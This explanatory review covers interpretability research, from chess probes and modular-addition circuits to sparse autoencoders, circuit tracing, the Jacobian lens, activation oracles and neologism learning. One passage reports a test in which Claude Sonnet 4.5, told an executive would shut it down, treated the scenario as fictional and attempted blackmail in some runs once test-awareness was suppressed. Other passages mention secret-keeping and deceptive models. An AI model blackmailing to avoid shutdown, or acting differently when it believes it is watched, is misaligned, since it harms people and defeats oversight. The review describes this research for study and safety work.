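Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, got a less encouraging result from another program. The program, a transformer (the design behind most language models) with 270 million weights, plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Using positions that experts had labelled with a theme, they probed four of the network's 18 layers for six concepts. In layers 2 and 5, the best probes were right about 80 to 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50 to 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

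They then tried Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, making memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table shows the accuracy of their best type of probe after training on standard chess only.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.29% | 76.53% | 6.76 |
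| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.60% | 75.83% | 8.77 |
| Control of the centre | 77.19% | 72.91% | 4.28 |
| Knight outposts | 83.60% | 72.36% | 11.24 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.33% | 71.25% | 7.08 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.68% | 74.59% | 11.09 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall as 10 to 20%. Across all three of their probe types, it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its representations become more "alien" as it gets better at chess. They use the word loosely to mean that the representations depart from human concepts.

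But they compared layers of one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. A deeper layer is a later stage of the same calculation, so the fall from layer 2 to layer 15 does not show that better players think less like people. If anything, their other result suggests the opposite. The network plays Chess960 at closer to an amateur level, and human concepts are also harder to read with probes in that game.

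The network may also have used the concepts and then discarded them. Its last layers have to produce a judgement about a move, and once the outpost has counted in the move's favour, those layers don't have to represent the outpost itself.

Or the network may store the concept in a form that the probe cannot detect. Suppose two activations, *a* and *b*, are each either 0 or 1, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is 1. A probe that compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold can get at most three of the four cases right. If it classifies (1, 0) and (0, 1) correctly, it must misclassify (0, 0) or (1, 1). The two activations still contain all the information needed, and a slightly more complicated probe would detect the concept.

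The probe may also be reading the wrong part of the network. The network handles each position as a row of 79 items, and two of the three types of probe read only the last, which represents the move. A concept could fade from that item and remain in the other 78. The third type reads all 79, but it did worst, scoring 66.77% for pawn play in the centre against 85.68% for the best type. In principle it could match one of the other two exactly by ignoring every item except the last. Its low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of training it on a few hundred positions more than they reflect the network.

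High accuracy in the early layers is ambiguous too. Those layers are close to the input, and much of a pawn structure is directly visible on the board, so the probe may be computing a concept that the network never forms. Researchers could check this by probing the raw board position or an untrained network. They could also alter the activations along the probe's direction in an early layer and see whether the network starts to choose moves that suit an outpost. If it did, the network would be using something like the human concept, even if no probe could find it by layer 15.

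Lomasov and colleagues showed that six human concepts become harder to read with these probes. They did not look for concepts that might have replaced those six, so their result is little help in estimating how many concepts only machines have.

### Similar concepts and learnable concepts

People may be able to learn a machine's concepts even when the similarity between the machine and people is low. Someone who has never studied chest X-rays might sort them by brightness or patient size, while a radiologist sorts them by disease. Their groupings would hardly overlap, yet the beginner can train as a radiologist. Similarity scores compare a machine with people as they are now, so they don't show whether people could learn a concept that only the machine has.

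A machine can score as highly similar to people and still have a concept they lack, just as an explanation can cover 99% of a model's answers and miss the dangerous ones. If two systems each represent 100 independent features of equal strength and share 99 of them, their CKA is 0.99, however important the remaining feature is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that measured agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations, and suggests studying representations through the tasks they serve. For a concept that people lack, one such task could be the test Schut and colleagues gave grandmasters, who studied AlphaZero's moves and then had to find better moves than they had before.

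The overlap between human and machine concepts is useful as a guide to where teaching could begin. If an unfamiliar concept in a chess program combines king safety with mobility, a teacher can start from those two ideas, which the pupil already knows. If the concept is more like the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied in photographs, the pupil will first need a tool that makes it visible.

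## What can be read from inside a neural network

The best-understood neural networks are tiny. One of them adds numbers by a method that nobody would guess from its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method fully enough to write it as a formula. Researchers can recover far less from a language model, though they now have several tools, some of which produce output in plain English.

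### A network that adds with waves

The network learned addition modulo a prime number, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by the prime and keeping the remainder. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, because dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Clock times work the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

To add *a* and *b* modulo a prime *p*, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score and picks the highest. The score is a weighted sum of terms of the form

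cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

for several whole numbers *k*. Each *k* gives a wave that repeats *k* times as *c* runs through the possible answers. If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, so every wave is at its peak and every term is 1. The table shows the terms for 5 + 4 modulo 7 with three waves of equal weight.

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
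| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One wave would be enough in principle, since only the right answer scores 1. But Nanda and colleagues used the prime 113, and with that prime any single wave gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998. Each wave gives that score to a different pair of wrong answers, so adding several waves puts the right answer clearly ahead.

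The network starts with only a separate label for each number. It learns a sine and a cosine for each label, which place the numbers round a circle, and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. Adding two numbers becomes adding two angles, as on a clock face.

This network was a one-layer transformer with a little over 200,000 weights, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It used five waves, and a sum of the five cosine terms accounts for 95% of the variance in its scores. Removing those five waves left the network no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

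The formula also helped explain a sudden jump in accuracy during training. The network soon memorised its training pairs, but it failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. By tracking the five waves, Nanda's team found that the general method had developed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers.

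Until someone found the method, the network was opaque, but a student who knows some trigonometry can follow every step of it.

### The same answers by another method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the Clock and find that similar networks can use a different one. They trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position draw on others, and it learned the Clock. The second had constant attention, which made it harder to multiply two inputs. Like the first, it placed the numbers around circles, but it then took the midpoint of the two inputs.

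All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices. For each wave, the score is

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The second factor is the Clock's formula, and the first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, and with *k* = 1 the Clock scores the right answer 1 in both cases. The Pizza scores it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. The network compensates by using several circles. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three.

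Someone who looked only at the circles would have concluded that both networks used the Clock. The Pizza network's scores might have seemed to confirm this, since the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of their variance when the researchers isolated a single circle. But the Pizza formula accounted for over 99%, so the Clock would have been a plausible but unfaithful explanation of that network.

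Some of the networks used neither method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how the waves arise from random starting weights. Three years after the first explanation, researchers were still working out details of how networks learn one piece of arithmetic. A language model with 70 billion weights is about 300,000 times as large as these networks, and nobody knows in advance what formula to look for in it.

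### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's activations usually mix many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a lot of text and save the activations *x* at one layer.
2. For each direction *d*ᵢ in the dictionary, the autoencoder computes a strength, *f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *t*ᵢ). Most strengths should come out as zero.
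3. It rebuilds the activations from the directions, *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.
4. Training adjusts *e*, *t*, *d* and *b* to reduce the loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the activations and the copy. The second part is a penalty for using directions, scaled by λ. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the directions long and the strengths small.

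Take a layer with two activations, (3, 4), and a dictionary that contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild the activations with strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can do it alone with a strength of 5, so the penalty on total strength favours it. But if the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.1, the lowest loss comes from a strength of 4.95, and the rebuilt activations are (2.97, 3.96). The penalty causes this small error even though the dictionary contains exactly the right direction.

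The remainder is larger when the dictionary lacks a direction, or when the network stores something in a form that no short sum of directions can capture. Researchers can measure how much the remainder matters by replacing the real activations with the copy and checking how much worse the model predicts text, but they can't easily tell what is missing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that gaps in a dictionary's coverage are unpredictable. A researcher who finds no direction for deception therefore cannot conclude that the model has no concept of it.

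The directions also come without names. A person, or often another language model, reads the passages where a direction is most active and proposes a label, such as "names of bridges". To score the label, a model is given only the label and some new passages, and predicts which passages will activate the direction. If 50 out of 100 passages activate it and 90 of the predictions are right, using the label is much better than guessing.

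Researchers have found no label that scores well for some directions. Such a direction might represent a concept that only the machine uses, but it might also be a mixture that a larger dictionary would separate, or an artifact of the autoencoder's training. A missing label is therefore only weak evidence of a machine-only concept.

A good score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. Regularities in text, such as repeated words, can survive a pass through random weights, so a label can describe the passages correctly even when the model has learned nothing.

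Researchers disagree about how useful the method is. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and moved effort to other work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has continued to develop sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new "turn-averaged" version, though the researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

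### Circuit tracing

Researchers can know which concepts are active in a layer without knowing how one leads to another. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced circuit tracing to find these connections. They replace the units that do most of the calculation at each position in the text with a substitute made of dictionary directions. The substitute learns to produce the same output as the units it replaces, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to copy its own input.

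The substitute is never perfect, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction wherever its output differs from the original's. They also keep the original's attention pattern. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same answer as the original on that one prompt.

In this version, the effect of one direction on another is simple enough to calculate exactly, and the researchers draw these effects as a graph. The graph runs from the words of the prompt to the possible next words, and arrows between the active directions show how much each one adds to the next. The researchers remove the weakest arrows and group directions with similar meanings. They then test the graph by suppressing a group in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph implies.

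One graph traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model activated possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line, so it was planning how the line would end. Another graph showed that the model added numbers by a different method from the one it described when asked.

These cases come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, so a typical prompt is harder to explain than the examples suggest. An arrow from a correction shows that something mattered, but not what it was. The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so the graph does not explain why the model drew on one word of the prompt and not another.

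### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower set of concepts, those that a model could readily mention. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would change what the model writes at that point or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, which removes what a concept does only in a particular prompt and keeps its general effect.

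The result for each layer is a table of numbers, *J*, which converts the activations at that layer, *h*, into the last-layer activations they would tend to produce. The model already has its own table, *W*, for turning last-layer activations into scores for words. Apart from some rescaling, the lens combines them:

scores = *W* *J* *h*.

The highest-scoring words are the ones that *h* makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never says them in this conversation.

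For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens gave 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In both cases people can follow intermediate steps that the model never writes down, and the swap shows that the model used "spider" to reach its answer.

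The lens covers a small part of the activations. Usually about 25 words are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. But they have a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept, such as a particular sport, into the part the lens covers, which had only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item and name it, and tried to change the item by swapping one part or the other for that of a new item, at equal strength. Swapping the covered part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

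The model uses the rest of its activations for many tasks that don't require a word for what it is doing. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in fluent Spanish.

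When writing text with lines of equal width, the model can also start a new line at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. No numbers appear in the lens while it does this, but they do appear when a prompt asks for the length of the line, and swapping them changes the answer. People easily understand line length, so content outside the lens is not necessarily beyond human understanding, and another tool may reveal it.

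Suppressing the ten most active words at each position, over a wide range of layers, had similarly uneven effects. Accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. It did better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

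The lens has helped researchers check how a model behaves in tests. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given information that a company executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model processed the scenario. It never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs, but when the researchers suppressed the words connected with tests, it did so in 13. The model therefore behaved well partly because it represented the situation as unreal, although it did not attempt blackmail in most runs even when those words were suppressed.

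The lens can produce only words, or pieces of words, that are already in the model's vocabulary, which is a serious limitation for machine-only concepts. Even "prompt injection", a familiar term for hostile instructions hidden in a text, comes out as two separate words. A concept with no human name could appear only as an odd collection of words, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some readouts, which might be noise, concepts that need several words, or real content they fail to recognise. They have not established how often each occurs. In roughly the first third of the layers, almost all the readouts are uninterpretable, either because those layers contain nothing that can yet be put into words or because the lens can't read what they contain.

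### Models that describe another model's activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The models answer in whole sentences, which can express more than a list of words. The researchers insert the activations into the prompt where words would normally go, then add a question in English. During training, they know the right answers from the text that produced the activations.

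They then tested the oracles on a model that gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracles had to identify the word from the model's activations, although their training had not included activations from any model trained this way. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends the method to models that generate images.

More training on the same kind of case can make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also used models with secret words and found that oracles trained on those models' activations could develop blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor who asks such an oracle about a hidden concept might get a fluent answer that leaves it out.

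Oracles also need training questions with known answers, which nobody has for a concept people have not yet identified. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which do not need such questions. One language model turns an activation *h* into a short description, and a second model turns the description back into an activation *ĥ*. Training rewards both models for making the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. The setup resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of English in place of the list of strengths.

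That reward doesn't require the English to make sense, so the researchers first train both models on summaries of text written by Claude. After full training, the rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals.

A description can allow good reconstruction and still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, in which the initial summaries were deliberately false. One described a poster for a Latin American textile workshop as a text about Portuguese fishing villages. The resulting autoencoder recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started from truthful summaries. A judge model rated only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims about the text as accurate. The figure for the second was 7.6%, down from 21% before reconstruction training.

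The two models can apparently develop a code in which false statements carry the right information. But part of the explanation may be simpler, because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, recovered 67% of the variance. Much of an activation may therefore depend on the last word, and the summary's other claims may add little.

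Descriptions of larger models can be more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's autoencoder was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of its claims about a named person or thing, and 24% of its claims about other details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims does not fall with training. Readers can rely more on themes that recur across neighbouring words than on a particular detail.

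Comparing claims with the text is an imperfect test, because a description may be true of the text without matching what the network represented, and the network may represent something false about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested whether editing a description changed the model's behaviour as expected. For the couplet about the rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The couplet changed to match the edit in about half the attempts.

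The researchers also used descriptions to find causes they could check by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. These examples support the descriptions much better than the descriptions' fluency does, because people can inspect training examples without using the autoencoder.

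### Whether stronger networks are easier to read

Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and helped found this kind of research, has conjectured that networks become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as they improve. According to Evan Hubinger's 2019 account of this view, very simple models are easy to understand because they contain so little. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they have only crude versions of useful concepts. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clear and familiar, but far beyond it their concepts become increasingly unlike ours.

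In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger image networks are easier to read. They showed people pictures that strongly activated a unit in a network and pictures that barely did, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. People did no better on networks that were larger or trained on more pictures. None of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

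This counts against a steady improvement with size, but less clearly against Olah's conjecture, which is about ability and concepts. A network could have clear concepts spread across many units, as sparse autoencoders assume, and people would still find each unit confusing.

Newer results from language models give the rising part of the curve some support. When Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap of spider for ant with 50 similar prompts, it produced the expected answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But Opus did no better than Sonnet, and all three models learned from human text, which may be why they use human concepts. The researchers say they do not know how the part of a model that their lens covers changes with the model's size.

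The falling part of the curve is harder to test because it concerns systems well beyond human ability, such as AlphaZero in chess. Human concepts became easier to detect in AlphaZero as it improved from a beginner's level, as Olah would expect, but the probes could find only the concepts that McGrath and colleagues had trained them to find. To learn whether the program's concepts became stranger once it passed the best humans, researchers would have to search the later copies for anything they use that human concepts don't explain.

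Tech Xplore's *Human understanding of AI can't keep up with its advancement, researchers say* (2026) summarises an editorial in *Science* by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. They warn that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it, while AI systems are getting better at understanding human behaviour. The editorial doesn't measure this gap, and the tools for studying models have improved too. Researchers can compute the Jacobian lens once for a model and then read any activation with little further computation. But confirming that a readout means what it seems to mean still takes a separate experiment, and the number of readouts that need confirming grows as people use the models for more things.

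## Having a model put its own concepts and reasoning into words

Many tools for reading activations describe what they find in words people already have. The Jacobian lens, for example, can show a concept only through words in the model's existing vocabulary. Researchers can instead add a new word for a concept and ask the model to define it. They can also ask a model how it reached an answer, or read the reasoning it writes along the way. All of these methods produce fluent English, but it is difficult to tell whether what the model writes is true.

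### Why machine concepts might need new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words (neologisms) for machine concepts they want to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. A useful word has the right amount of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs round one table, because they would hardly ever use it. The word "thing" covers so much that it conveys very little. A complete record of a network's sums has too much detail. The remark that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position has too little, because it doesn't help anyone predict the next move.

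A new word can also stop people from assuming that a machine's concept matches the human one. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found that a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would label its concept sentiment*ₘ*, with an *m* for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out.

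People can know a word without understanding the concept it names. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim gives the example of the Korean word "jeong", a non-romantic affection somewhere between liking and love that takes time to grow. She thinks a foreigner would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it properly. For this reason, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want new words for concepts just beyond what a learner already knows.

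Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim disagree with people who expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself as models grow. They argue that models will probably keep reacting to patterns people cannot reason about, such as the tiny changes to a photograph that make a network misclassify it. They also argue that superhuman machines are likely to widen the gap. This is less convincing, because a machine can be superhuman just by being faster.

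Other people want a complete map of a network's circuits, simplified as little as possible. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but that the map was not enough to understand the animal. They also ask how much detail would be enough, since nobody wants a machine's intelligence explained in terms of the atoms in its chips.

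The objection that existing words are enough is harder to answer, because people can describe a new idea by combining old ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that it may be possible to describe any concept this way, though the description might be long and awkward. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. If every machine concept can be described in English, a concept without its own word is slow to discuss but not impossible to understand.

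### How to train a new word

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists to its first layer. Neologism learning adds one token and trains only that token's embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, as follows:

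1. They froze all of the model's weights.
2. They added a new token and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single", as a starting point.
3. They collected questions and added a request to each, such as "Give me a ~ answer", with the new token in place of the ~. They paired each question with one reply that showed the concept and one that did not.
4. They used gradient descent to adjust the new embedding until the first kind of reply became more likely.

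The model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word, because nothing else has changed.

The training compares the probability of each reply with its probability at the start. For a reply that had probability *p*₀ at the start and now has probability *p*, let *g* = ln(*p*/*p*₀). If *g*₁ is the value for the wanted reply and *g*₂ the value for the unwanted one, the loss is

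−ln σ(β(*g*₁ − *g*₂)) − ln σ(β*g*₁),

where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ) and β is a constant. At the start both values are 0, so the loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. If β is 0.2 and training brings *g*₁ to 10 and *g*₂ to −5, the loss falls to about 0.18. The first term favours a large difference between the two replies. The second prevents training from creating that difference by making both replies less likely.

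Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had earlier used a similar method to make a word for Gemma's own concept of a good answer. An earlier version of Gemma answered each question several times and scored its answers. The researchers then trained the word to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones.

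The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. But when the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest, so the new word reflected something true about Gemma's scoring, which a person can understand from one sentence.

### Asking the model what the word means

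Hewitt and colleagues then trained words for seven kinds of reply, using 700 questions for training and 100 others for testing. They measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score).

Gemma's usual replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. The word closed 98% of the gap, bringing the average reply down to about two sentences.

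They also asked Gemma what the new words meant, a method they call self-verbalization. For a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such replies show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The training had included examples of wrong answers but no description of them.

A model can easily make up a definition, so Hewitt and colleagues tested the definitions by replacing the new word with them and measuring the replies again. They call this plug-in evaluation. The table shows the share of the gap closed by each new word, by a long definition, and by Gemma's synonyms.

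| Kind of reply | New word | Long definition | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** | **39%** |

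The long definitions did almost as well on average as the words themselves, but scores above 100% raise that average. The definition of the word for wrong answers scored 127% because it included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, which produced replies even more wrong than the training examples. Capping each result at 100% lowers the average for long definitions from 83% to 78%.

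A definition can also pass the test without matching the new word. For example, a string of random letters and a believable but false date are both wrong answers to "When did the war end?" The test shows that a definition produces the intended behaviour, but not that it describes what the embedding does inside the model.

Gemma also had help writing the long definitions. It answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction. For the word that made Gemma say "like" more often, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have relied on the extra "likes" in Gemma's answers rather than on a description of the habit. If so, Gemini inferred the word's meaning from Gemma's behaviour, as a person could have done.

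Single synonyms did much worse. The first synonym closed only 15% of the gap on average, leaving out the word for single-sentence replies, for which Gemma offered "statement". Some synonyms also seem to describe the word that the embedding started from. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself, none of which closed more than 5% of the gap. So a synonym may be strange because of the starting point and not because of anything the model learned.

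### The word "lack"

In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had been trained to associate with single-sentence answers. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about this research, the team first took this for a failure. Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed three ingredients and then wrote "Repeat."

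The word "lack" had a similar effect on Gemini-2.5-Flash, cutting its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems to people unrelated to the original but has the same effect on a model. The effect in Gemini suggests that the link is not just an accident of one trained embedding, although both models come from Google and may have learned it from similar data.

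It would help to know whether other odd words shorten replies. If "Give me a brick answer" also cut them to about 16 sentences, the effect would come from the strangeness of the request rather than from the word "lack" itself.

Even if the link is real, "lack" is a machine-only synonym for brevity rather than a machine-only concept, because people understand brevity. Only the connection between "lack" and brevity is unfamiliar, and it becomes less puzzling once you have seen the recipe, since a "lack answer" is one with nearly everything missing.

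### Concepts that people did not choose

The researchers chose nearly all the concepts in these experiments and could already define them. Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five more complicated concepts, such as references to islands, but each already had a description in English. The results show that a model can sometimes learn something from examples alone and then explain it in English, but not that it can explain a concept that people lack.

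Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for replies that Gemini gives a higher probability than a reference reply, by at least 0.03 natural-log units per byte of text. If both replies are 500 bytes long, Gemini gives the first at least 3 million times the probability of the second. People can state this rule, but they don't know which features of a reply lead Gemini to give it a higher probability.

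With the new word, Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. They had trained the word alongside two others, one for short replies and one for replies with more numbers. They suspect this helped, because some of the short examples were also more probable. But the word did more than shorten replies, since only 4% were short when the researchers asked for replies that were both probable and full of numbers.

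This experiment measured whether Gemma could follow the word. For a person to understand it, Gemma would also have to explain it. Researchers could give people Gemma's definition and ask them which of two new replies Gemini gives a higher probability. If the definition raised their accuracy from 50% to 70%, they would have learned something about a concept that a machine had defined.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on a different model, Mistral 7B. A word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a word for answers suitable for schoolchildren closed 69.2%. But giving the model the English instructions they had used to produce the training examples instead closed 94.8% and 85.7%.

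For these concepts, existing words worked about as well as new ones or better. This isn't surprising, because people had started with an instruction and trained each new word to imitate it. A new word would be more useful for a concept that nobody knows how to express in an instruction.

Mistral also produced some new words. When Park and colleagues asked it to describe answers for schoolchildren, it sometimes used "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that the model failed to write the new token because it had never seen the token in a reply, and that "poornessily" was the result rather than a word coined for an idea that English lacks.

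Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, also trained the model to produce the new word. They trained it to name the behaviour in a passage, say which of two passages had more of it, and choose a change that would remove it. Asking similar questions about passages the model had not seen would test its grasp of a word more thoroughly than a list of synonyms does. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) extends the method to skills. The aim is for a model to combine skills it learned through separate new words.

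### Teaching through conversation

Kim and colleagues propose that language models should adapt their explanations to each person, as a good teacher does, instead of giving everyone the same written definition. In this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, a model would help a person understand it over several turns of conversation, keeping track of what she knows and what confuses her. It would also take the initiative, for example by clarifying a point she hadn't asked about.

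They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model, talking to a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The program could introduce a new concept under a label such as "super_chess_37", give her puzzles slightly beyond her ability, and answer her questions as she worked. If she failed a puzzle, it could go back to an idea she already knew. This hypothetical example describes a way to teach machine-only concepts but doesn't show that people can learn them.

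The method depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is meant to teach, and they recommend inspecting a model's internals when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. Researchers could then compare the model's explanations with the effects of each change.

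*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the resulting explanation depends on how the conversation goes, so two people asking the same model about the same decision could get different accounts. This makes the explanations hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary for others to examine. But a summary can only record what the model said, and even a fluent explanation may not match the calculation behind the answer.

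An explanation can help the pupil play better chess and still be false about the program. To show that she understood the program, she would therefore also have to predict what it does after a change to its activations.

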